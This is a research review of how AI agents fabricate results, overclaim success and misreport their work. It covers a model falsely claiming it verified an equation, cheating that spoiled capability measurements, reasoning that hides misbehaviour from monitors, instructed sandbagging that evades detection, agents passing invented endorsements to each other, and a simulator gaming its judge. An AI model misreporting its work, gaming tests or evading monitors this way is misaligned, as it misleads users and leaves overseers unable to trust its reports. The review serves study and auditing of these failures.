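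GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more seriously in OpenAI's internal coding work than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI observed it cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI's monitor concluded that the model knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the expected answer and that the integral in the draft had never produced it.

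Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to over 270 hours of human work. Excluding those attempts removed some of the most informative tasks. METR concluded that none of its figures was a robust measurement. This finding is about cheating rather than dishonest reporting, but it shows the risk of accepting an apparent success without examining the work.

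GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of OpenAI's honesty tests. In one, the model works on coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, and graders check its final message for false claims about actions, tools or verification. In the other, the model gets a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Astra on the coding test and ten times as often on the search test. On later versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 8 and 16 times as often as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI ran the original tests without its products' standard instructions against such deception. Because it chose difficult cases, the rates don't show how often users would encounter false claims.

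OpenAI also said that Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed coding tasks, 34 compared with 73. This is weak evidence about false reports, because serious flags cover behaviour such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehaviour, although a false report can do serious harm if someone relies on it. The lower-severity flags are more relevant, and they also fell, including in the categories associated with deception.

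### Differences from OverclaimBench

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the file reviews they left incomplete. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI counted all kinds of conversations, most of which don't involve a long review. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were for such reviews, and an agent left seven unfinished and misreported all seven, this would add only 0.7 percentage points to the rate over all requests. OpenAI's figure also measures a change from the previous model, so the overall rate could fall by 30% and still be high for a particular kind of task.

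The two measures also count different things. OverclaimBench counts an agent's silence about skipped files as misleading, whereas OpenAI's monitors rely mainly on evidence in the chain of thought, and an agent that never considers the skipped files leaves no such evidence.

GPT-5's training on impossible tasks may also have been too narrow to help with these reviews. In those tasks, something outside the model's control, such as a missing image or a broken tool, prevented it from succeeding. In OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models had working tools and room in their context for every file, so to report honestly, they would have had to admit that they had stopped early.

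Delegation can also lead to false reports, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them. This could help explain why honest admissions became rarer when Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents. It also limits what a company can learn from the main agent's reasoning.

### Reliance on readable reasoning

Most of OpenAI's traffic figures depend on models revealing their misbehaviour in the chain of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and better able to control what it writes. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, a user asked a history question and told the model not to reason about it. Astra wrote about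 sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then answered correctly.

Part of the fall in Astra's flags could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less, rather than from better behaviour. The coding and broken-search tests are less affected because they assess the model's final message. Google has also found that a model can stop mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning while still taking them, after a training run accidentally penalised such mentions.

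In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when cases where either model showed this awareness were excluded, so stated awareness doesn't explain that improvement. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

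Apollo Research tested Astra for three days. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests even if it were misaligned.

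Outsiders have trouble checking these results. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the Astra system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Outside auditors could make rough estimates by replaying public conversations instead of private traffic. When OpenAI did this with 100,000 public WildChat conversations, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Without the full chain of thought, auditors would also miss some of the deception that OpenAI's monitors can detect.

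### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also falsely appear unable to do something. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose in evaluations, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this behaviour. The result does not show that Astra underperforms without being instructed to.

A monitor that has access only to a model's actions may be unable to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. If the model also reported an obstacle that didn't exist, its report would look like an honest admission of failure. OpenAI created the obstacles it used to train GPT-5 to admit failure, so it knew the admissions were true. In ordinary research, someone has to check whether the obstacle exists. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, but it ran its tests in simulations, and a model may behave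 differently in real work.

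## Audits of reports by deep research agents

Reports by deep research agents are hard to check because one report can cite more than a hundred web pages. A citation implies that the page exists and supports the sentence beside it, and many readers also assume that the agent read the page. Some audits test these assumptions using only the finished report, while others also examine the agent's trajectory.

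### From plan to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, a planner first writes an outline. The main agent, called the orchestrator, then relies on subagents called researchers, which send queries to a search tool. For each query, the tool returns text from the top three pages and a summary of all three. The researchers write notes with citations, and the orchestrator writes the report from these notes, so it often cites pages whose content reached it only through the notes.

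Different faults can enter at different steps:

| Fault | Step where it can enter | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | Writing, when the model generates an address instead of copying one | The addresses the search tool returned |
| A real source that the agent never opened | Reading, when the agent relies on a short extract in the search results | The log of page requests |
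| A finding the source does not contain | Note-taking or writing | The text of the page |
| An invented figure or method | Writing, when a planned section has no material | The log of searches and calculations |
| A false claim of exhaustive search | Searching, when the agent stops early, then writing | The queries, and a separate list of relevant sources |

Summarising one page produces far fewer mistakes than combining several. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sampled sentences summarising a single page contained a mistake, compared with 62.0% in AI-Q's summaries of several pages and 70.8% in the sentences written by AI-Q's researcher agents. These figures count lost citations as well as invented content, and the systems use different models.

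### Nonexistent and unopened sources

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two deep research agents had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for eight ordinary models with web search. The difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which cited 113 addresses per question. Of these, 13.3% were probably invented, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent cited 41 addresses per question, and if both agents answered the same questions, its rate was about 3.6%, lower than the average for the ordinary models.

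More recent agents often cite real pages without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the logs of two models that each wrote 65 research reports using a web search tool. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For about two-thirds of the reports, the agent opened no pages. Luna worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters (about 100 words).

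An agent that cites a page it never opened makes a fabricated claim of action only if it also claims to have read the page. An extract from the page may be enough to support a simple fact, such as the date of an announcement, but it can easily leave out the conditions under which a finding holds.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues also measured what they call smoothing, in which a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. For example, one report concluded that one way of building image generators looked more promising than another. It cited a paper in which people preferred images from Emu3, a model of the first kind, to those from SDXL, a rival. But in the same paper, Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test.

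To find such cases, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI system searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that contradicted or limited the conclusion. GPT-5 then judged how much the conclusion would have to change to fit the evidence. On one of the four sets of questions, the results for the commercial systems were:

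| System | Conclusions judged | Important qualification missing, or worse | Major distortion, or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 430 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 443 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 445 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 435 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

GPT-5, the judge, probably exaggerates the gap between Luna and Gemini. On a sample of 73 conclusions, scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), it gave Luna an average of 1.71 and Gemini 3.04, while a human annotator gave them 1.96 and 2.71. The annotator agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's verdicts that a conclusion lacked an important qualification or had a worse problem. The ranking is more reliable, since the annotator and all three AI judges the researchers tried put Luna ahead of Gemini.

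Unread pages explain only part of the problem. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents it had cited, the share of conclusions missing an important qualification, or worse, fell only from 61% to 51%. Instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence reduced it to 44% without the documents and to 25% with them. For Luna, the documents and instructions together reduced the share from 29% to 12%. The models could therefore qualify their conclusions much better than they did by default, but they needed both the documents and the instructions.

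An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions and measured the share of relevant statements that none of a report's listed sources supported. Among the deep research agents, that share was 12.5% for GPT-5, 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for YouChat, 90.2% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity.

These figures should be treated with caution, and the products have since changed. Perplexity's citations were accurate 58% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with almost none of the statements in its reports having support, although the accurate citations may have accompanied statements that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on three other measures, so the table may contain an error. The LLM judge's ratings of whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with people's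 ratings (0.62). The software also could not retrieve about 15% of the pages, so a statement supported only by a page behind a paywall could count as unsupported.

### Invented methods and incomplete searches

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) analysed about 1,000 reports, written for 100 tasks with detailed requirements, and sorted their failures into 14 types. The most common type, at 18.95% of all failures, was inventing plausible methods, data, cases or references. The researchers call this "strategic content fabrication", but their definition is based on what the reports contain and provides no separate evidence of intent.

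One task was to review twenty years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, including a statistical analysis of publications from authoritative databases. Perplexity's agent planned 11 chapters, then found that it could not access the databases. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with content it had generated itself, so the finished report had the required form but no publication data behind its analysis.

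The tasks may have encouraged this. One required a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methods, results and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. An agent that cannot carry out a study still has to put something in the results section. Similarly, the required answer formats in Guo and colleagues' experiments left little room to report a broken tool. Another agent, AFM, invented no results when asked to rank the ten leading quantum-network research groups. It explained how to do the analysis but ranked no groups, which the researchers counted as a failure to understand the request.

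Deep research agents also miss most of the papers that experts cite on a topic. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.92% of them. In a later test of three current agents, the best found 25.14%, and these agents found more mainly because they listed more papers. Experts' lists are incomplete too, and an agent may find useful papers that an expert left out. Still, if such an agent's report claimed to cover all the important work, the claim would probably be wrong, as many of the claims to have reviewed every file were.

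### Answers that meet only some of the conditions

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied a simpler form of incomplete research. They collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. For example, a question might ask for a novelist who was born in Norway, trained as a doctor and won a particular prize. An agent might name a Norwegian-born novelist who won the prize without checking the medical training. The researchers use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent treats a question as solved while a condition remains unchecked or unmet.

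To detect it, they had another model, gpt-oss-120b, keep a ledger of each run. For every candidate answer and condition, the ledger recorded whether the search results confirmed the condition, contradicted it or left it unknown. It also recorded whether the agent's reasoning affirmed the condition, denied it or did not address it. A final answer counted as underverified if the evidence left at least one condition unconfirmed. In a human check, the method's verdicts were 93% accurate.

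Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent tested, gave underverified answers to 52.1% of the questions. The rate was 72.6% for WebExplorer and 94.9% for ASearcher, the least accurate agent. Tongyi got 56.7% of the questions right, but about a third of those correct answers (19.1% of all questions) lacked evidence for at least one condition. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish these answers from properly checked ones.

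The ledger revealed four patterns, which can occur in the same run. In the novelist example, the agent might:

- state that the novelist was a doctor without finding any evidence (bare assertion);
- overlook a page showing that the novelist studied law instead (overlooked refutation);
- repeat similar searches without learning anything new, then answer anyway (stagnation);
- never consider the medical training (premature exit).

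Only the first pattern, bare assertion, requires the agent to affirm something without evidence. It occurred in 20% of Tongyi's runs, compared with 40% for stagnation and 33% for premature exit. The 52.1% figure therefore measures inadequate checking rather than fabricated claims of having checked. It also counts a condition as unverified if the agent correctly remembered it from training but found no evidence for it during the run.

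Showing an agent an updated list of confirmed conditions helped some models much more than others. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Tongyi's underverified rate fell by less than one point. All the agents in the study use open models, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial products.

### Checking one citation

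Hirsch and colleagues use an example to show how to check a citation step by step. A researcher subagent wrote that PwC US, an accounting and consulting firm, had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI. It added that this "represents roughly 0.5% of annual fee income". It cited only a PwC press release.

The audit first checks that the source exists, as this press release does. For citations in final reports, it compares each URL with those the agent's tools returned and removes invented ones.

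The next step is to check whether the agent opened the press release, which requires the log. The press release was among the documents the researcher received, so at least some of its text reached the agent, but the agent may not have received the whole page.

The last step is to compare the sentence with the source. The press release supports the $1 billion investment but does not contain the 0.5% figure. The agent did not make the figure up. According to the log, it came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article, which the researcher failed to cite.

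The figure could still be wrong or misleading. Annual income would have to be about $67 billion if the figure refers to one year's share of the investment, or $200 billion if it refers to the full $1 billion. It is unclear from the sentence which calculation applies, or whether the income is that of PwC US or the worldwide firm.

### Final reports compared with trajectories

Auditors can check the final report of any product, which is what readers receive. But when a citation fails, the audit can't show whether the agent misread the page, never opened it or confused it with another source. The cause matters because an agent that never opens pages needs a different remedy from one that misreads them.

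Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, used trajectories to separate some of these cases. They counted a claim as misattributed if the cited document didn't support it but another document the agent had retrieved did. If nothing in the recorded run supported the claim, they counted it as fabricated. Their 100 tasks included 25 questions that they had altered so that no correct answer existed:

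| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unanswerable questions rejected | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 32% | 16% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 72% | 0% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 8% | 24% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 80% | 0% |

Salesforce's agent had one of the lower fabrication rates but by far the highest misattribution rate, so its main weakness was matching claims to the right sources. It also rejected more of the unanswerable questions than any other agent, but this doesn't show good judgement, because it got none of the answerable ones right. Qwen's agent had the same problem. The other 75 tasks were those on which two test agents had hallucinated most, so all these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

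Hirsch and colleagues likewise found that claims that fail a citation check are often not fabricated. In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. Only about 31% of the traced errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes. For TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model, 95% of the traced errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attached to sources that did not contain them. The study covers only 20 questions, and its automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of the 50 sentences checked.

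A trajectory can also expose a problem that an audit of the report would miss. In one case, an orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, including details that were missing from the notes it had received. Some of those details appear on the cited page, so a reader could find support for them there, even though the agent had no evidence for them in its own record. The model may have remembered them from training, or guessed.

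The accuracy of a trajectory audit depends on how complete the record of the agent's run is. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed the commercial agents' runs from what the agents' websites displayed, and Grok's website did not show its planning. If an agent read a page that the website didn't list, an auditor could count a true claim from that page as fabricated. Even a complete log of searches and page requests may not show which passage the agent used for a given sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that agents should link each important claim to specific evidence as they work, including evidence that contradicts it.

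## Studies of false results passed between agents

An agent's report often goes to another agent. If the second agent builds on a false result in that report, its work can be wrong even if it makes no mistakes of its own, and it may repeat the result in its own report without indicating the source.

### Routes from one agent to another

False results pass most directly from a subagent to its manager, which may pass them on unchecked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may do this. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied AI search systems in which one model plans the research and another carries it out. In one run, the planner asked for economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The searcher failed to retrieve them but didn't report this, so the planner kept making requests that failed for the same reason. A planner can also reject correct results. In another run, the searcher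 correctly gave 2016 as the publication year of the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the planner rejected the answer because it had the year as 2022. Instructing searchers to report their failures helped only a little.

An agent that resumes a long task in a new session depends on records from the earlier one, such as a checklist or progress file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a resumed agent that ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete without changing any code. Its claim matched the text in its context but not the state of the project. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment tends to persist from one session to the next on the same project, though this could be because the sessions share the same code and developer rather than because of false records.

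A shared memory or a broadcast message can carry a claim to many agents at once. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that once an agent stores an unverified claim in shared memory, others can retrieve it and treat it as a premise, and each repetition makes it look better supported. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten fixes that agents had broadcast to other agents as passing, and 40% of the claims about code failed, though ten claims are too few for a reliable rate. An agent that trusts such a message may skip its own precautions.

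False results can also enter training when a simulated environment returns false tool outputs or a grader rewards a model for claiming success.

### The chance of an error across five stages

Suppose a task passes through five agents, and each invents a result 5% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If each invented result has a 30% chance of being caught, the chance that a given agent invents one that goes uncaught is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%. The chance that this happens at least once across the five agents is then 1 − 0.965⁵, or about 16%.

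Both results assume that the agents err independently, but agents that share a model tend to fail on the same tasks. In the extreme case, all five invent the same result on the same 5% of tasks. The chance of at least one invention falls to 5%, but all five agents then support every invention. Independent agents would all invent a result in only about 3 of every 10 million tasks. Agreement between copies of one model is therefore much weaker evidence that a result is true than agreement between independent agents.

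Checks by several agents also catch fewer errors when the agents tend to miss the same ones. If four later agents each had an independent 30% chance of catching an error, all four would miss it 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If they always missed the same errors, that figure would rise to 70%.

Agents that read each other's claims can also lose their independence, even if they run on different models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked together on behalf of different people or organisations. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok-4.6. The study found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents occasionally repeated calculations.

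In one run, a lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". It had not checked the outlets itself, so its claim that they agreed relied on the other agent's account. Agents also accepted false reports of failure. When one agent wrongly said it had no access to something, the others stopped trying.

The agents had private files and tools, and in some scenarios only one could browse the web. The others sometimes could not directly check a claim, so the finding may not apply to agents that share a workspace.

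### Failures in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of these problems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The first version drew on seven frameworks for building teams of agents, more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators, and the current version draws on 1,642 trajectories. Some teams included a verifier, but its checks were often superficial.

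MAST covers teamwork failures in general, and the agent teams it studied used older models, so it doesn't show how often false results spread today. Researchers measure this spread by planting a known error and tracking it. Gurram used a similar method with single agents, altering one tool call.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. They put the claim, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. An agent counted as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and adoption averaged 89.2% in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

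These rates probably overstate how easily a stray error spreads, because agents have good reason to follow their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final output. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework, where the claim affected the final output in 46.7% of runs on one set of logic and calculation tasks.

The adoption rate also depended heavily on where the error started. In LangGraph, a framework in which a manager directs several workers, the adoption rate was 100% when the error started with the manager and 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, which has a similar structure, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

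Xie and colleagues model this spread like an infection. In each round, an agent that reads the output of *k* agents who have adopted a claim adopts it too with probability *1 − (1 − β)ᵏ*, where *β* is the chance of adopting it from one agent's output. For a group in which every agent reads every other, they estimated *β* at 0.37, so the chance rises from 37% with one source to 75% with three. The estimated chance of dropping the claim was only 2.5% per round. However, they fitted these values to the spread of a meaningless codeword, so the values measure how readily agents copy text rather than how readily they accept a false statement.

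The study also reports that agents produced more contaminated output when corrections came later, with an average of 1.0 rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This number rises almost automatically with delay and doesn't show whether the late corrections worked.

### False figures in a chain of agents

An error can become harder to recognise as agents rework it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to answer questions about company accounts. A researcher took figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency without seeing the filings. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase,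 the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the report.

The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage, most of them 15% to 40% away from the true value. GPT-4o, which read each stage's output without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher agent's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer agent's. Part of this drop may have occurred because later agents left out some of the figures. In a separate test of the chain without checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report.

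Singh and Pawar then used a program to compare the figures with the correct ones. When the program checked after every agent, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the final check could only detect errors, not correct them, so it had little chance of improving the report. The program also had the correct figures, which a real system would often lack.

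The paper estimates that 24.6% of errors escape the first check, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third, and attributes the rise to facts becoming embedded in prose. These percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. The third check caught 10.7% of all errors, but only 24.6% were still present when it ran, so it caught roughly four in ten of those that remained. The first check caught nearly eight in ten. Later checks were less effective, but the decline was smaller than the published rates suggest. The paper also multiplies the three rates, which predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, well below the measured 16.2%.

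### Team structure and inherited work

A central agent that checks other agents' results can limit errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations. By their measure, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and by 4.4 when a central agent coordinated the work. The separate agents didn't communicate, so the higher figure reflects a lack of checking rather than agents misleading one another.

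Teams can still be worth using. Centrally coordinated agents did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, although separate agents did 70.0% worse on a planning task. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, subagents also reduced the total number of misleading reports.

Some newer models are good at correcting false work that they inherit. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on tests or written a false record. A good teammate, by their standard, checks and repairs the work, tells the team, and makes no false claims about it. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone:

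| Model | Score on inherited work |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% |

There were only 30 of these tasks. A model could also lose marks by finding the problem but failing to tell the team, so the scores don't measure how often models believed the false record. The results may differ from Shekkizhar and colleagues' partly because a model that takes over a session can inspect the files itself. Models that reliably reported one teammate's misconduct sometimes missed it in larger teams because they hadn't inspected all the work.

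### A false endorsement in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and access to a group chat. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes many "self-serving falsehoods" by these agents, but avoids calling them lies because no agent stated an intention to lie in its chain of thought and then did so.

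One of the agents' goals was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate, explicit rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Opus 4.1 had correctly interpreted the rejection it received. Although its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim, Opus 4.1 used the claim in its emails.

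The agents exaggerated the claim more as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually described it as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and, for a different goal, to games journalists. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Tekofsky doesn't say how many of those mentioned Heifer. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

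Sonnet 4.5's mistake explains only part of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently invented roughly the same claims as Haiku. No misleading message prompted the emails to journalists promoting a puzzle game, but the agents still made up users and testimonials. These cases look more like a shared tendency to fabricate than copied errors.

An agent can also mislead itself through its memory. o3 often invented placeholder data when it got stuck, then forgot that the data were fake. Other agents sometimes caught its false claims. When o3 announced that it had won a vote on its leadership, Sonnet 3.7 looked up the result and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Tekofsky chose these examples because they were interesting, so they don't show how often agents spread or correct false claims.

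### False assurances in simulators and grading

Developers can train agents in a simulated environment, where a language model writes the tool outputs that a real computer would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one such simulator, which was trained to predict the next output in records of real runs. Its reward came mainly from an LLM judge, which scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy. Exact checks by a program counted one-ninth as much as the judge's scores.

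During training, the simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted outputs. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

The team used three countermeasures. The program's checks tied part of the reward to correctness, the judge required an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, and the software sent the judge only the prediction. The paper doesn't report how often the false assurances appeared.

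An agent trained in a simulator with this fault could read that an action had succeeded when a real computer would have returned an error. Its final report would match its tool output but still be false. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not test whether agents learn to make false reports this way.

A grader can create the same incentive if it reads the agent's report without examining the work. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier assistant, SALMON, that added statements to its answers calling them helpful or perfect. Its developers responded by adding a rule against judging its own performance. But in another experiment they cite, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although responses structured to manipulate the judge did better.

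## Theories of why training produces fabrication

Training could produce fabrication in several ways. One is a grader that rewards agents for claiming success. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. A single reward for a long attempt can reinforce false statements along with good work. Fabrication may also come from the human text that models learn from, or from differences between training and use.

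### The incentive to guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is never worse. If the test instead deducts *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess scores *p − c(1 − p)* on average, which is above zero only if *p > c/(1 + c)*. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine.

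Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist because developers choose and adjust models by their scores on popular tests, which rarely give credit for answering "I don't know". Only one of the ten tests they examined gave any credit for that answer.

The researchers trace plausible wrong answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model whose probabilities match those of its training text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but abstaining would lower its test scores.

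A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates this conflict. Four leading models answered SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method, even though it made all four models more reliable.

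The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was larger, but without the double-checking method, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered. The scoring rule alone can't explain this, because the question included it. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right, or instructions may only partly change a learned tendency to guess.

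This theory explains invented facts better than invented actions. A guessed birthday might be right and score a point, but writing "I ran the tests" doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct. If a program checks only the answer, the claim adds nothing to the reward. Training would favour the claim only if it influenced the grader or tended to accompany successful work.

### A simple model of reporting

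When the grader does read the agent's report, a similar calculation applies. Suppose an agent can do a task, skip it and claim to have done it, or skip it and admit this:

| Behaviour | Average reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | *R − k* | 0.6 |
| Make a false claim | *R − q(R + P)* | 0.7 |
| Admit that the work isn't done | *a* | 0.1 |

Here *R* is the reward for apparent success, *k* the effort the work takes, *q* the chance that the grader detects a false claim, *P* the penalty for being caught and *a* the reward for an honest admission. A false claim earns *R* if undetected and *−P* if the grader catches it, which gives the formula in the table. With the example's invented values (*R* = 1, *k* = 0.4, *q* = 0.2, *P* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1), the false claim earns the most.

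The term *k* could represent a penalty for long outputs or the risk that an honest attempt fails, and need not mean that a model dislikes effort. For example, careful work that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6. If the model sometimes makes false claims during training and they earn more reward than the alternatives, training will make them more common, even if the model never calculates these rewards.

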